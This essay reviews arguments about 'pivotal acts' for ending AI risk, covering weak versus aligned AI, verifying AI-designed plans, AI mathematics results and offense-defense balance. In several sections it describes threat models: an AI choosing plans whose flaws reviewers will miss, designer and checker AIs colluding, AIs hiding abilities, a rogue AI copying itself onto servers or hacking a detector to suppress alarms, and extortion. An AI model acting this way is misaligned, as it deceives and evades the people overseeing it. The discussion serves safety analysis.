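They make up a quarter of the group, so they need the votes of just over a third of the others. They are also the most capable minds in existence. A method that selects for producing important new ideas has probably selected for persuasiveness too, because it is hard to distinguish skill at explaining why an idea matters from skill at persuading. They can argue that waiting is dangerous, since the limited AI might be manipulating everyone, or a future version of the method might create a powerful mind that hides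 its strange values. They know the second danger is real because they are an example of it. If they win the vote, the group launches a Sovereign with a goal that nobody has properly examined.

The writer thought that people clever enough to build the limited AI might notice any flaw in its goal, but that this was far from guaranteed, because giving an AI a goal takes different skills from judging whether the goal is a good one. Similarly, being able to put a man on the moon doesn't mean being able to predict what the moon programme will do to society. The best judge in a small group of enhanced people might also be worse than the best among billions of ordinary people, especially when working in a hurry.

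The writer cites a proposal called parliamentarian coherent extrapolated volition as evidence that such flaws can go unnoticed. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. According to the writer, the parliamentarian version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and their influence grows with the amount of harm they want to do. The writer believed the result would be far worse than extinction. Arbital's page on coherent extrapolated volition presented this version, but the problem went undetected for years, and Yudkowsky added a description of it only in 2023.

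The argument doesn't depend on uploads or a change of values. In the same post, the writer imagined a limited AI controlled by a large population of ordinary people, who need a two-thirds majority in a referendum to launch a Sovereign. One side has that majority now, but the other side grows every year. If the larger side's support is 70 percent and falls by one point a year, it will lose its power to act in a little over three years. It therefore has a reason to launch its favoured AI at once, even if a century of study would be wiser.

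In a later comment, the writer imagined a version of the act with as much legitimacy as possible. The United Nations Security Council authorises an AI that shuts down all other projects, and voters around the world choose the next AI's goal, again in a great hurry. All but one of the goals on offer would turn out well. The exception leads to an AI that reduces suffering and shrinks the population so gently that humanity dies out over a few dozen generations without anyone minding. A final judge can veto the outcome, but the judge turns out to be a very anxious mind that dislikes objecting to things. Shutting down the other projects would have saved everyone from almost certain death, but humanity might still go extinct because there was too little time to find one mistake.

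The writer acknowledged that each added detail makes a scenario less likely, but argued that a single scenario is enough to refute the claim that no such path exists. That's true, but one scenario doesn't show how likely such paths are. It is easier to accept the writer's practical suggestion that people start looking for flaws in proposed goals now. The writer pointed out that this could reduce the danger even if nobody found a good goal, since describing the flaw in the parliamentarian version had presumably removed most of the risk from it.

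The argument is a particular problem for Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who would get their centuries of thinking time only if none of them had a reason to stop early. The designers of the limited AI could try to guarantee this time by having it block any launch for, say, a thousand years, regardless of how the group voted. The rule would have to be permanent, because a majority afraid of losing its power wouldn't be restrained by a rule it could repeal. The few people who wrote the rule would then be deciding how long everyone else had to wait.

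## Why a weak and safe AI was said not to be enough

Much of the danger in a pivotal act comes from the strength of the AI that carries it out. Governments would have less reason to seize a weaker AI, its owners could do less harm by misusing it, and a mistake in aligning it wouldn't kill everybody. Yudkowsky heard so many proposals to use a weaker AI that he answered them at several points in *AGI Ruin*, and he concluded that "There are no pivotal weak acts."

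An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm, whatever its goals. A weak pivotal act would be one that such an AI could carry out and that would still stop every dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky's example of a passively safe system was a sponge, which stays harmless even if its makers are wrong about everything else, but making one doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He compared an AI strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design keeps the reaction under control.

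People often asked Yudkowsky why nobody just uses AI for some particular job that seems safe. He thought the job sometimes takes much more powerful thinking than they realise. Even more often, doing it would leave other developers free to build a dangerous AGI. For example, one idea was to improve public debate by having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which Yudkowsky thought would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI.

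### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's reasons are scattered over his list, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. An act that saves the world must stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI.
2. People can't carry out such an act now. If they could, they wouldn't have to wait for an AI.
3. So the AI has to work out something that people couldn't work out for themselves.
4. An AI that can do this can also work out how to do great harm, so it isn't safe through weakness.
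5. Developers can't teach it only the ability it needs through millions of cheap, harmless practice runs.
6. People can't fully check a plan that they couldn't have found, so they can't make the AI safe by checking its plans first.

If this argument is right, anyone who wants to use an AI for a pivotal act has to align it. The argument rules out only ways of avoiding the alignment problem, so an aligned AI might still be able to perform such an act.

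The claim about practice runs depends heavily on the task. A program can lose a million games of chess or fail to prove a theorem without hurting anyone, but a failed batch of self-copying machines can do harm. An AI that produces only written work therefore looks like the best hope for a weak pivotal act, and Ngo proposed several versions of that idea to Yudkowsky.

### What people cannot do without an AI

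The argument that a weak and safe AI is not enough works only if people can't perform a pivotal act because nobody knows how. If the obstacle is instead that the task would take too many hours or cost too much, such an AI could help by doing enormous amounts of ordinary work. Suppose that keeping track of the world's AI chips meant comparing billions of shipping records. No office could afford enough clerks, but a program that matches serial numbers could do it and would be about as safe as ordinary office software.

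Yudkowsky argued that ordinary work wouldn't be enough because anyone trying to stop AGI is up against other developers who don't want to be stopped and are about as capable. Those developers can probably get around any measure that people of ordinary ability can think of. When Ngo suggested monitoring every AGI project, Yudkowsky objected that the AI wasn't doing much of the work, and asked why people couldn't do it now. He thought the obstacle was politics rather than cost, so using AI to make monitoring cheaper wouldn't remove it.

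Yudkowsky also wrote that it takes a lot of power to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. It does, but not all of that power has to come from the AI. A government already has inspectors, courts and an army. It may lack only one piece of knowledge, such as how to tell from outside what a data centre is computing, and the AI that finds it could be quite weak. Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to act, so this doesn't refute him, but it means his argument depends on a political judgement as well as on facts about AI.

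### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks a useful AI would also be dangerous because skills carry over from one task to another, and he illustrates this with red and blue cars. In 2021 he granted that somebody could in principle build an AI that can drive only red cars. But he claimed that developers will first get one that can drive both, because training keeps whatever improves the score, including methods that work for both colours. The developers could try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but they would then be aligning a capable system, which they hoped to avoid.

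Yudkowsky's main example was humanity. Evolution rewarded people for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could also run nuclear power stations. He also pointed to an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected developers to need separate training for many different fields. GPT-3 learned from text alone and turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued. When Ngo suggested training AIs in settings where a long attention span is useless, Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that was trained on about 380 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and could then handle about 4,000.

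In a written statement of his views that September, Ngo drew the opposite lesson from the same decade. AIs had beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft and solved protein folding, all with far less generality than most people thought they would need. He expected this to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. He thought a species with only the general intelligence of chimpanzees would be better at science than humans if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Similarly, he thought an AI trained only to answer questions might have about as much trouble acting in the world as chimpanzees have with science.

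Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, doubted the comparison because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Yudkowsky asked what limited set of questions would be enough to save the world without making the AI dangerously general.

The car analogy states Yudkowsky's claim clearly but is poor evidence for it, because a car's colour has nothing to do with driving. He and Ngo disagreed about whether designing molecules and manipulating people are as similar as driving two cars of different colours. The evidence they cited is mixed, since systems trained on one game stayed narrow while systems trained on text didn't.

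They also disagreed about which mistake people are more likely to make. Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know how a skill works imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump different skills together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens. He said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything able to see can also hear.

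### Checking a plan nobody could have found

Point 6 is false as a general rule, because people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For much larger numbers, finding the factors can be beyond every computer on Earth, while checking them still takes a fraction of a second.

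The claim that people couldn't reliably check an AI's work is more plausible for plans that affect the world. It is clear what counts as a right answer to a multiplication, but someone checking a design for a molecular machine wants to know everything it will do, including things nobody has thought to ask about. Yudkowsky's example was a person in the thirteenth century with a complete and accurate design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. They could find out by building one, but people couldn't safely test an AI's design that way if a failure would kill everyone.

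Whoever writes a plan may also be trying to fool the person checking it. Yudkowsky pointed out that no checker could guarantee the effects of a plan written by an equally smart, hostile human. The checker would have to find every flaw, since a single hidden one could be enough to cause harm.

Ngo asked whether an AI would be safer if it only wrote plans for imaginary situations. Yudkowsky thought it might be slightly safer, but with about one extra line of code, someone could give it a description of the real world and carry out the answer. Soares illustrated the worry with a plan for founding a company that makes its owner rich almost every time, whatever goes wrong. Such a plan would be dangerous no matter who or what wrote it, because it must include ways of dealing with every competitor, perhaps by finding and exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

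Still, an incomplete check can be very useful. Suppose that 90 percent of an AI's plans are lethal, and that reviewers catch nine in ten of the lethal ones and approve all the good ones. Out of 100 plans, they approve 9 lethal and 10 good, so an approved plan has a 47 percent chance of killing everyone. That risk is horrifying, but it is just below the 50 percent that Yudkowsky said he would accept from a pivotal AI. If the reviewers catch 99 percent of the lethal plans, the risk falls to about 8 percent. It isn't clear why he demanded complete checking here but not complete alignment.

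He could answer that the AI chooses which flaws the reviewers face. A system that understands its reviewers will submit plans whose flaws they are likely to miss, so their success rate will fall far below nine in ten. The calculation therefore works only for an AI that isn't much better at hiding flaws than people are at finding them. Ngo expected the first useful AIs to be like that, but Yudkowsky thought such AIs would be too weak to matter.

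The reviewers could use a second AI to check the designs. Yudkowsky imagined a designer that secretly wants staples and a checker that secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its designs. This only works if the checker can verify the commitment, which he thought took more than human-level intelligence. A weaker checker couldn't make the deal, but a clever designer might be able to fool it.

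### An AI that does alignment research

Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act was alignment research done by an AI. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the alignment work. He thought systems trained mainly to predict things would lack much of what people use to pursue goals. People want power largely because evolution rewarded their ancestors for getting it, and nobody would train a research AI that way. There might be a long period in which AIs were good enough to help with alignment but not inclined to take over.

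Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because it involves AI code and human psychology. An AI that can write AI code may be able to improve itself or build something smarter. An AI that has to explain its ideas to people needs to know what they find convincing, which would also help it deceive them.

He expected any alignment method that worked to be about 98 percent keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need. The other 2 percent would be getting it to think about the one dangerous topic it does need without coming up with a way to kill its operators. This is hard to do with an AI that researches alignment, because its job is to think about how AIs work and what their operators want.

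This is a good objection to handing the whole problem to one AI. It is less convincing for the many smaller jobs that make up research, such as running experiments, finding bugs and sorting through results, which require little insight into anybody's mind. But the remaining jobs would then limit how fast research could go. If AIs instantly did a fraction *f* of the work and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or five times as fast with 80 percent of the work automated.

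Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he expected at most two years between the first AGI and a fatal one, so AIs would have to do 98 percent of the work, almost certainly including the judgements that people would least like to delegate. Somebody who thinks alignment needs only ten more years of work would need AIs to do only 80 percent of it, and could leave those judgements to people.

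Solving alignment also doesn't stop a careless developer who ignores the solution, so somebody would still have to end the acute risk period. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied more generally that aligned AIs could reduce the risk through many contributions without any single decisive act.

### The argument over theorem-proving

As a clearer case, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said his view ruled out very little. If an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, he would want researchers to drop everything else and work on that.

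Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-checkable proof of the ABC Conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Developers might then build a system that learned huge numbers of proof patterns by practising against itself and combined them with a very deep search. It might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but he thought it was plausible.

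The aliens matter because they make proving a theorem enough to save humanity. In the real world, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would do that. Arbital's theorem-proving oracle has the same problem.

Ngo thought that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove small results in order to prove bigger ones. He thought that something in the AI would also have to direct its search, but that this part might not need to reflect on itself. He would worry less about an AI trained only on fields like mathematics if it were about as smart as a "village idiot" than if it were at Einstein's level.

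Yudkowsky thought science was considerably more dangerous for an AI to do than mathematics. People have to read and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. A scientific AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects. Ngo suggested an AI that only studies data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be safer than an AI that does its own experiments, but couldn't think of a pivotal act for which it would be enough.

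In his comments on Ngo's written statement, Yudkowsky said he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends. He was much less willing to believe that an AI could safely design nanomachinery before then. He thought it was no coincidence that, of the two, only nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act.

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a transcript published in February 2022. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out to be like Go, so that AIs could do it with shallow thinking. Yudkowsky also suspected that mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and pointed out that AIs had mastered Go but not mathematics. He would be astonished if matching the best human mathematicians proved harder for an AI than inventing nanotechnology.

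Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test whose result they would predict differently. Ngo asked about a future language model that could argue competently with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky thought it could do this by rearranging arguments it had read, and that this had little to do with the ability to do science. If a later model produced correct scientific papers, he would suspect that its shallow knowledge had added up to something deep. That might be right, but it makes his view hard to refute. A success can mean either that the task was easier than he thought or that the AI is more dangerous than it looks, and the paper doesn't show which.

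### What happened in mathematics in 2026

AIs began to produce research mathematics in quantity in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems set by experts, and warned that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In May, the company shared an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results, each solving or making substantial progress on an open problem.

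An early version of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September, found those ten results, and people then wrote them up with the model's help. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its Sol model. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

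The largest release came on 6 October, from another unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about one in eleven. That isn't a success rate, because OpenAI chose results it considered significant and may have left out correct but minor ones.

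International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* includes among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Another claim is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. This would be a large step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, Yudkowsky's earlier example, which is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians haven't confirmed either claim. An independent panel that OpenAI consulted counted solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but hasn't endorsed them, and OpenAI didn't publish the prompts.

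The manuscripts illustrate the difference between finding a proof and checking one. Some come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For those, it hardly matters whether a person could have found the proof or whether the AI can be trusted. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, because a computer will also confirm a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

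Only about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. At three hours each, the 372 families come to about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro time, while experts typically need months or years to accept a single major result. So even in mathematics, where checking is easiest, an AI can produce arguments much faster than people can check them, and reviewers of nanomachine designs would have no equivalent of Lean.

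If the results hold up, they fit the order Yudkowsky expected, with mathematics before nanotechnology. They also give Ngo some support, because AIs have reached a level of mathematical skill that worried Yudkowsky and haven't destroyed the world. This support is limited, because Yudkowsky had said that skill at proving theorems would probably carry over more slowly than other skills to taking over the world. The results also don't show that the thinking behind them was shallow. Astra is a general model, not the narrow mathematician Ngo had in mind. This fits the red-car argument, but companies also have commercial reasons to build general models, so it doesn't show that a narrow one was out of reach.

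None of the announced results would stop anyone from building an AGI. Yudkowsky's condition required both an AI that proves theorems beyond human reach and a theorem whose proof would save the world. The AI, which looked like the difficult part in 2021, may now exist, but nobody has identified such a theorem.

A mathematical AI might still help with alignment problems that somebody has stated precisely. For example, MIRI spent years trying and failing to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to get itself shut down. An AI might find one, or prove that none exists under certain assumptions, and software such as Lean could check the proof. People would still have to judge whether the formula describes the systems that companies actually train, because Lean can only check the mathematics.

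### Whether the failure to find one is evidence

Yudkowsky wrote that people had looked for a weak pivotal act and that nobody had named one because "nothing like that exists". How strongly their failure is evidence against such an act depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. If someone initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one exists, and the search had a 50 percent chance of finding it if it did, the chance that one exists is still 33 percent after the search fails. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding it, the chance falls to 9 percent.

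The search may not have been so thorough. Few people had taken part by 2022, the subject was hard to discuss in public, and Yudkowsky kept his preferred act private. Some options also become visible only as the technology develops. Ngo pointed out that international limits on computing power were much less obvious before modern machine learning, because progress appeared to depend mainly on better algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that learning more about a technology doesn't always make it easier to control, though he agreed that a narrow supply chain for AI chips might help.

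Yudkowsky said that alignment might have simple solutions that nobody will find in time, and the same could be true of weak pivotal acts. In one of his examples, most researchers spent decades building neural networks with sigmoids, functions that work badly when a network has many layers, before they adopted a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), that works far better.

He also argues that there is no particular reason for such an act to exist. The AI would have to be good enough to do what people can't and still too weak to be dangerous. If intelligence were a single scale, that would leave a very narrow range, and a pivotal act would fall inside it only by luck. But an AI can be far ahead of people at one thing and far behind at others, as AlphaFold 2 is, so the range may be wider in some fields. This makes a weak pivotal act easier to imagine, but a developer who wants to rely on one still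 has to say what it is.

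## Why gradual progress was said not to be enough

Yudkowsky thought many modest improvements could be made and everyone could still die, because research would go on until somebody built a lethal system. Laboratories could test their systems more carefully, researchers could get better at alignment, and companies could fix the security holes that a hostile AI would use. Such improvements might reduce the danger even if no weak AI can end it with a single act, but he did not expect them to stop the research.

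Part of Yudkowsky's reason was that AGI would spread to ever weaker groups, as he had said in the 2021 chat. In *AGI Ruin*, he expected that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. He thought that if powerful developers all held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

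He also thought that one failure would be final. He wrote that, by historical standards, a deadline alone or having only one try alone would gravely threaten humanity, and that alignment has both.

This argument assumes that an attacking AI has an advantage over the people and AIs defending against it, that one unaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe even if hundreds of aligned ones exist, and that people get no second try. The second and third assumptions depend heavily on the first, because if defenders usually win, the world could survive several rogue AIs and learn from each of them.

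### When small steps add up

Dewey's survival curve used the number of AI projects, but the same calculation works with years. If each year carries a risk *r* of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a constant 5 percent risk, the chance of surviving twenty years is 36 percent, and the chance of surviving a century is less than 1 percent. A one-time cut in the risk from 5 to 4 percent raises the twenty-year chance to 44 percent, but the chance for a century is still under 2 percent.

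If the risk instead falls by a fixed share *d* each year, the chance of survival is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *r*(1 − *d*)) × (1 − *r*(1 − *d*)²) and so on, with one factor for each year. When *r* is small, this levels off near e^(−*r*/*d*) rather than falling to zero.

| Yearly risk, starting at 5 percent | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
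| Falls by a twentieth each year | 66% | 52% | 39% | 37% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 72% | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Falls by a tenth each year, but never below 1 percent | 72% | 64% | 47% | 28% |

Small steps can add up without any one of them being decisive, but they have to continue. In the last row, people make the same progress as in the row above for about fifteen years and then stop. The risk stays at 1 percent a year, so everyone will eventually be killed.

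The starting risk matters too. If the risk starts at 30 percent a year and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 4 percent. A pivotal act that kills everyone half the time and otherwise ends the danger at once would be better than those odds. If the risk started at 5 percent, gradual progress would be the better choice.

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch's second post on the subject, a critic of pivotal acts gave the example of a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. He thought the concept of a pivotal act excludes steps of this kind. Suppose the process reaches a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, and the risk is proportional to their number. If the risk starts at 5 percent a year and the process works, the chance of surviving indefinitely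 is 78 percent. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that the process fails, the overall chance is still 62 percent.

Yudkowsky's point about weaker groups fits into this calculation. If a fifth of careless developers reform each year but cheaper chips increase the remaining number by 25 percent, the total stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and so does the risk. The risk therefore falls only if something reduces it faster than cheaper computing raises it.

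### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published in the same month as Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano agreed that AIs might seize power abruptly and that the world might respond to the danger in a totally unproductive way. But he called the notion of a pivotal act "misguided". He thought aligned AIs could help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy" that such an AI would need to grow explosively.

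Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet. For example, a rogue AI might copy itself onto thousands of badly protected servers, or earn money from trades that people are too slow to make. If aligned AIs have already secured the servers and made the trades, the rogue AI has much less to work with, even if nobody has found and destroyed it.

One reader replied that using up some of this energy might look a lot like a pivotal act. Some of it may be impossible to use in any acceptable way. For example, an aligned AI can patch a server but can't cover the planet with self-copying machines just to stop another AI from doing so. The reader thought this might be the main disagreement between the two sides. The objection does seem to limit Christiano's idea to opportunities that a well-behaved AI could take without doing the damage itself.

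Christiano also disagreed about the order of events. He thought that before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. In his view, Yudkowsky was describing what would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI. He didn't expect AIs to hide their abilities until they were ready to strike, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

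Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but they disagreed about how many lessons from earlier work would carry over to it. Christiano argued that people can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before that attempt, and pointed to the small-scale models of alignment failures that researchers already had. Yudkowsky had himself written that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he expected some of the worst problems to appear only in systems strong enough to kill everyone.

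### Whether attack beats defence

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) describes a "many-to-one" problem, in which a defender has to protect many weak points but an attacker needs only one. If each of 1,000 computer systems has a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is only 37 percent. This matters much more when the world might not survive a single successful attack, as with an engineered disease, than when the damage is limited, as with a stolen password.

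In its page *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives the example of a virus that copies itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. It also argues that nobody can prepare a defence against technologies that only a much smarter AI could invent.

Historically, a state that invents a better weapon rarely conquers everybody, because other states copy the weapon. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this point but adds that AI might be different, because people have weaknesses an AI doesn't share. If an AI made the air unbreathable, people would have to spend enormous amounts on sealed shelters, while the AI wouldn't need to protect itself at all. This is a better argument than the general claim that attacking is easier than defending, because copying the weapon wouldn't help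 the defenders.

Attackers don't always have the advantage, though. In the discussion of *The offense-defense balance rarely changes*, a reader brought up public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Most people assumed this was impossible until it was invented in the 1970s. It strongly favours the defender, and online shopping depends on it. Aligned AIs might find more defences like this for computers, but it's harder to imagine one that would protect people's lungs.

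Yudkowsky imagined everybody falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, objected that in anything like today's society, this would probably doom the AI too. It would need people to run the power stations and replace broken chips. This gives an AI a reason to wait or bargain, but only until machines can do those jobs.

### Defence, deterrence and the cost of caution

The commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* who suggested that a safe AGI could provide vaccines and deter attacks also thought it could help rivals coordinate. It could design ways for them to trade and compromise, so that fewer had a reason to fight. Meanwhile, the leading project might use its advantages in research and business to grow peacefully until it had far more resources than any attacker.

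The argument therefore depends on how large an advantage attackers have. If a rogue AI has 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and aligned AIs have the rest, attack has to be more than 99 times as effective as defence, per unit of computing power, for the rogue AI to win. That may be true of an engineered disease, but it is a much stronger claim than saying attackers have an advantage.

Another reader worried about extortion, then withdrew the objection. It still deserves an answer, because an AI that doesn't care about people can threaten to kill them, and an AI that does care may give in. The commenter replied that the aligned AI could make threats pointless by committing itself to severe retaliation or to never giving in to blackmail. It might also refuse to hand over the whole future to prevent a smaller loss. And if somebody has managed to build a safe AI, people probably also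 have good tools for seeing what other AIs are planning. These replies are reasonable, but a commitment only works if the blackmailer believes it, and misjudging that could do great harm.

The commenter conceded a more serious problem, which is that caution may slow a project down. Suppose a careful project starts with four times the resources of a careless one and grows by 50 percent a year, while the careless one doubles each year. The careless project catches up in just under five years. Customers and governments that prefer a careful project could speed it up, but the commenter thought it was unclear which effect would be larger.

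Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, was more pessimistic and thought good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attackers would have an advantage, the good AGIs might lack resources, and people might not trust them enough to let them act. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. That left extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing all AGIs, building a massive defence system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people could no longer correct.

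A good AGI may know how to fix a weakness in every power grid, but the grid operators would have to trust it enough to let it into their control systems. They would be right to hesitate, since a bad AGI would make the same offer.

*You don’t understand the offense-defense balance (pt. 1)* warns that speeding up defensive technology brings risks that its supporters don't take seriously, and that it may do little to stop great powers from misusing the same technologies. The post recommends more work on political institutions that investigate threats and deal with them reliably.

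### Pivotal processes

Critch agreed that humanity needed to change course, but didn't want one company or one AI to make the whole change. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he described an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

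Critch would call this system a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He thought the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would see a single group trying to take charge. He admitted that it required solving a great many coordination problems and didn't claim that humanity would succeed.

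Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, and what would happen to countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to acknowledge frankly that such plans are scary, and that a plan can sound less scary just because it is vague.

An engineer who knew about hardware security thought that parts of the system were possible. People can already build computers that are effectively impossible to hack, with fixed code, very few outside connections and several separate processors that vote on every result. Another participant replied that this wouldn't work for the rogue AI detector. It has to take in a lot of data from unsafe machines, and people have to keep updating it, so it will probably be complicated enough to hack. An AI that hacked it could suppress the alarm until it had disabled the emitters.

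The engineer also suspected that the emitters would amount to missiles with a small explosive charge. If so, a false alarm would mean firing one at an innocent data centre, perhaps in another country. Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would work, so these objections don't refute his distinction between acts and processes. But they do show that a plan can still be violent when it is spread over many institutions.

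### The dispute over shunning the concept

Rob Bensinger of MIRI welcomed the idea of pivotal processes in a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, but he objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Suppose someone sees only a 10 percent chance that humanity will need one. If people have learned that only villains talk about pivotal acts, then in that 10 percent of cases somebody will have to improvise one at the last minute. Bensinger thought people should spend years analysing the options instead.

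He also said that "safer" could mean either that an action is unlikely to cause a disaster or that it is unlikely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a careful AGI project that takes extra steps may cause less harm itself, but the delay may let a faster, careless project destroy the world. He therefore liked friendly ways of slowing the whole field, but not anything that slows the most careful project while it is deploying its AGI.

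Bensinger is right that banning a subject is a poor way to prepare for it. But Critch was mainly worried about laboratories that intend to carry out a pivotal act, and people can study an emergency measure without joining a company that plans to use it.

The critic who had suggested winning over developers a few at a time gave planned pivotal acts only a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance, and proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's idea seriously.

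A related complaint was that the term "pivotal act" encourages people to think up heroic actions. The commenter who wanted to abolish the term compared AI with a nuclear power station. A commando team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor properly, but engineers make power stations safe by improving many parts of the system and adding layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to another. The commenter thought that looking for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

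The reply was that AGI is new, so the rarity of heroic rescues in the past is weak evidence about whether this case needs one. A rule that is usually right can still fail without warning in an exceptional case. Bensinger had also argued that complicated plans can fail at more points.

Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different kinds of plan. A plan that needs all ten of its steps to succeed, each with a 90 percent chance, works 35 percent of the time. If three layers of protection each stop 90 percent of accidents, only one accident in a thousand gets through. The second figure assumes the layers fail independently, which is reasonable for pumps and valves but much less reasonable for an AI that is looking for a way past all of them.

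*Critical review of Christiano’s disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) suggests the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act". This term leaves open what form the defence takes, but keeps the point that somebody has to align an AI capable enough to help with it.

### Gradual and sudden progress

Part of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how AI will improve. *Continuity Assumptions* describes a "Discrete World" with only two kinds of AI. Weak systems won't kill anyone but won't help solve alignment either, while strong ones could help but will kill everyone by default if they are unaligned. Methods that work on the weak systems usually fail on the strong ones. In such a world, years of small safety improvements might eliminate the risk from weak systems but barely reduce the risk from strong ones.

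Bensinger wrote that some things change smoothly and others don't. He expected a jump in this case because he considered AGI a new invention, not an enlarged GPT-3, and he denied that he was starting from a general belief in sudden change.

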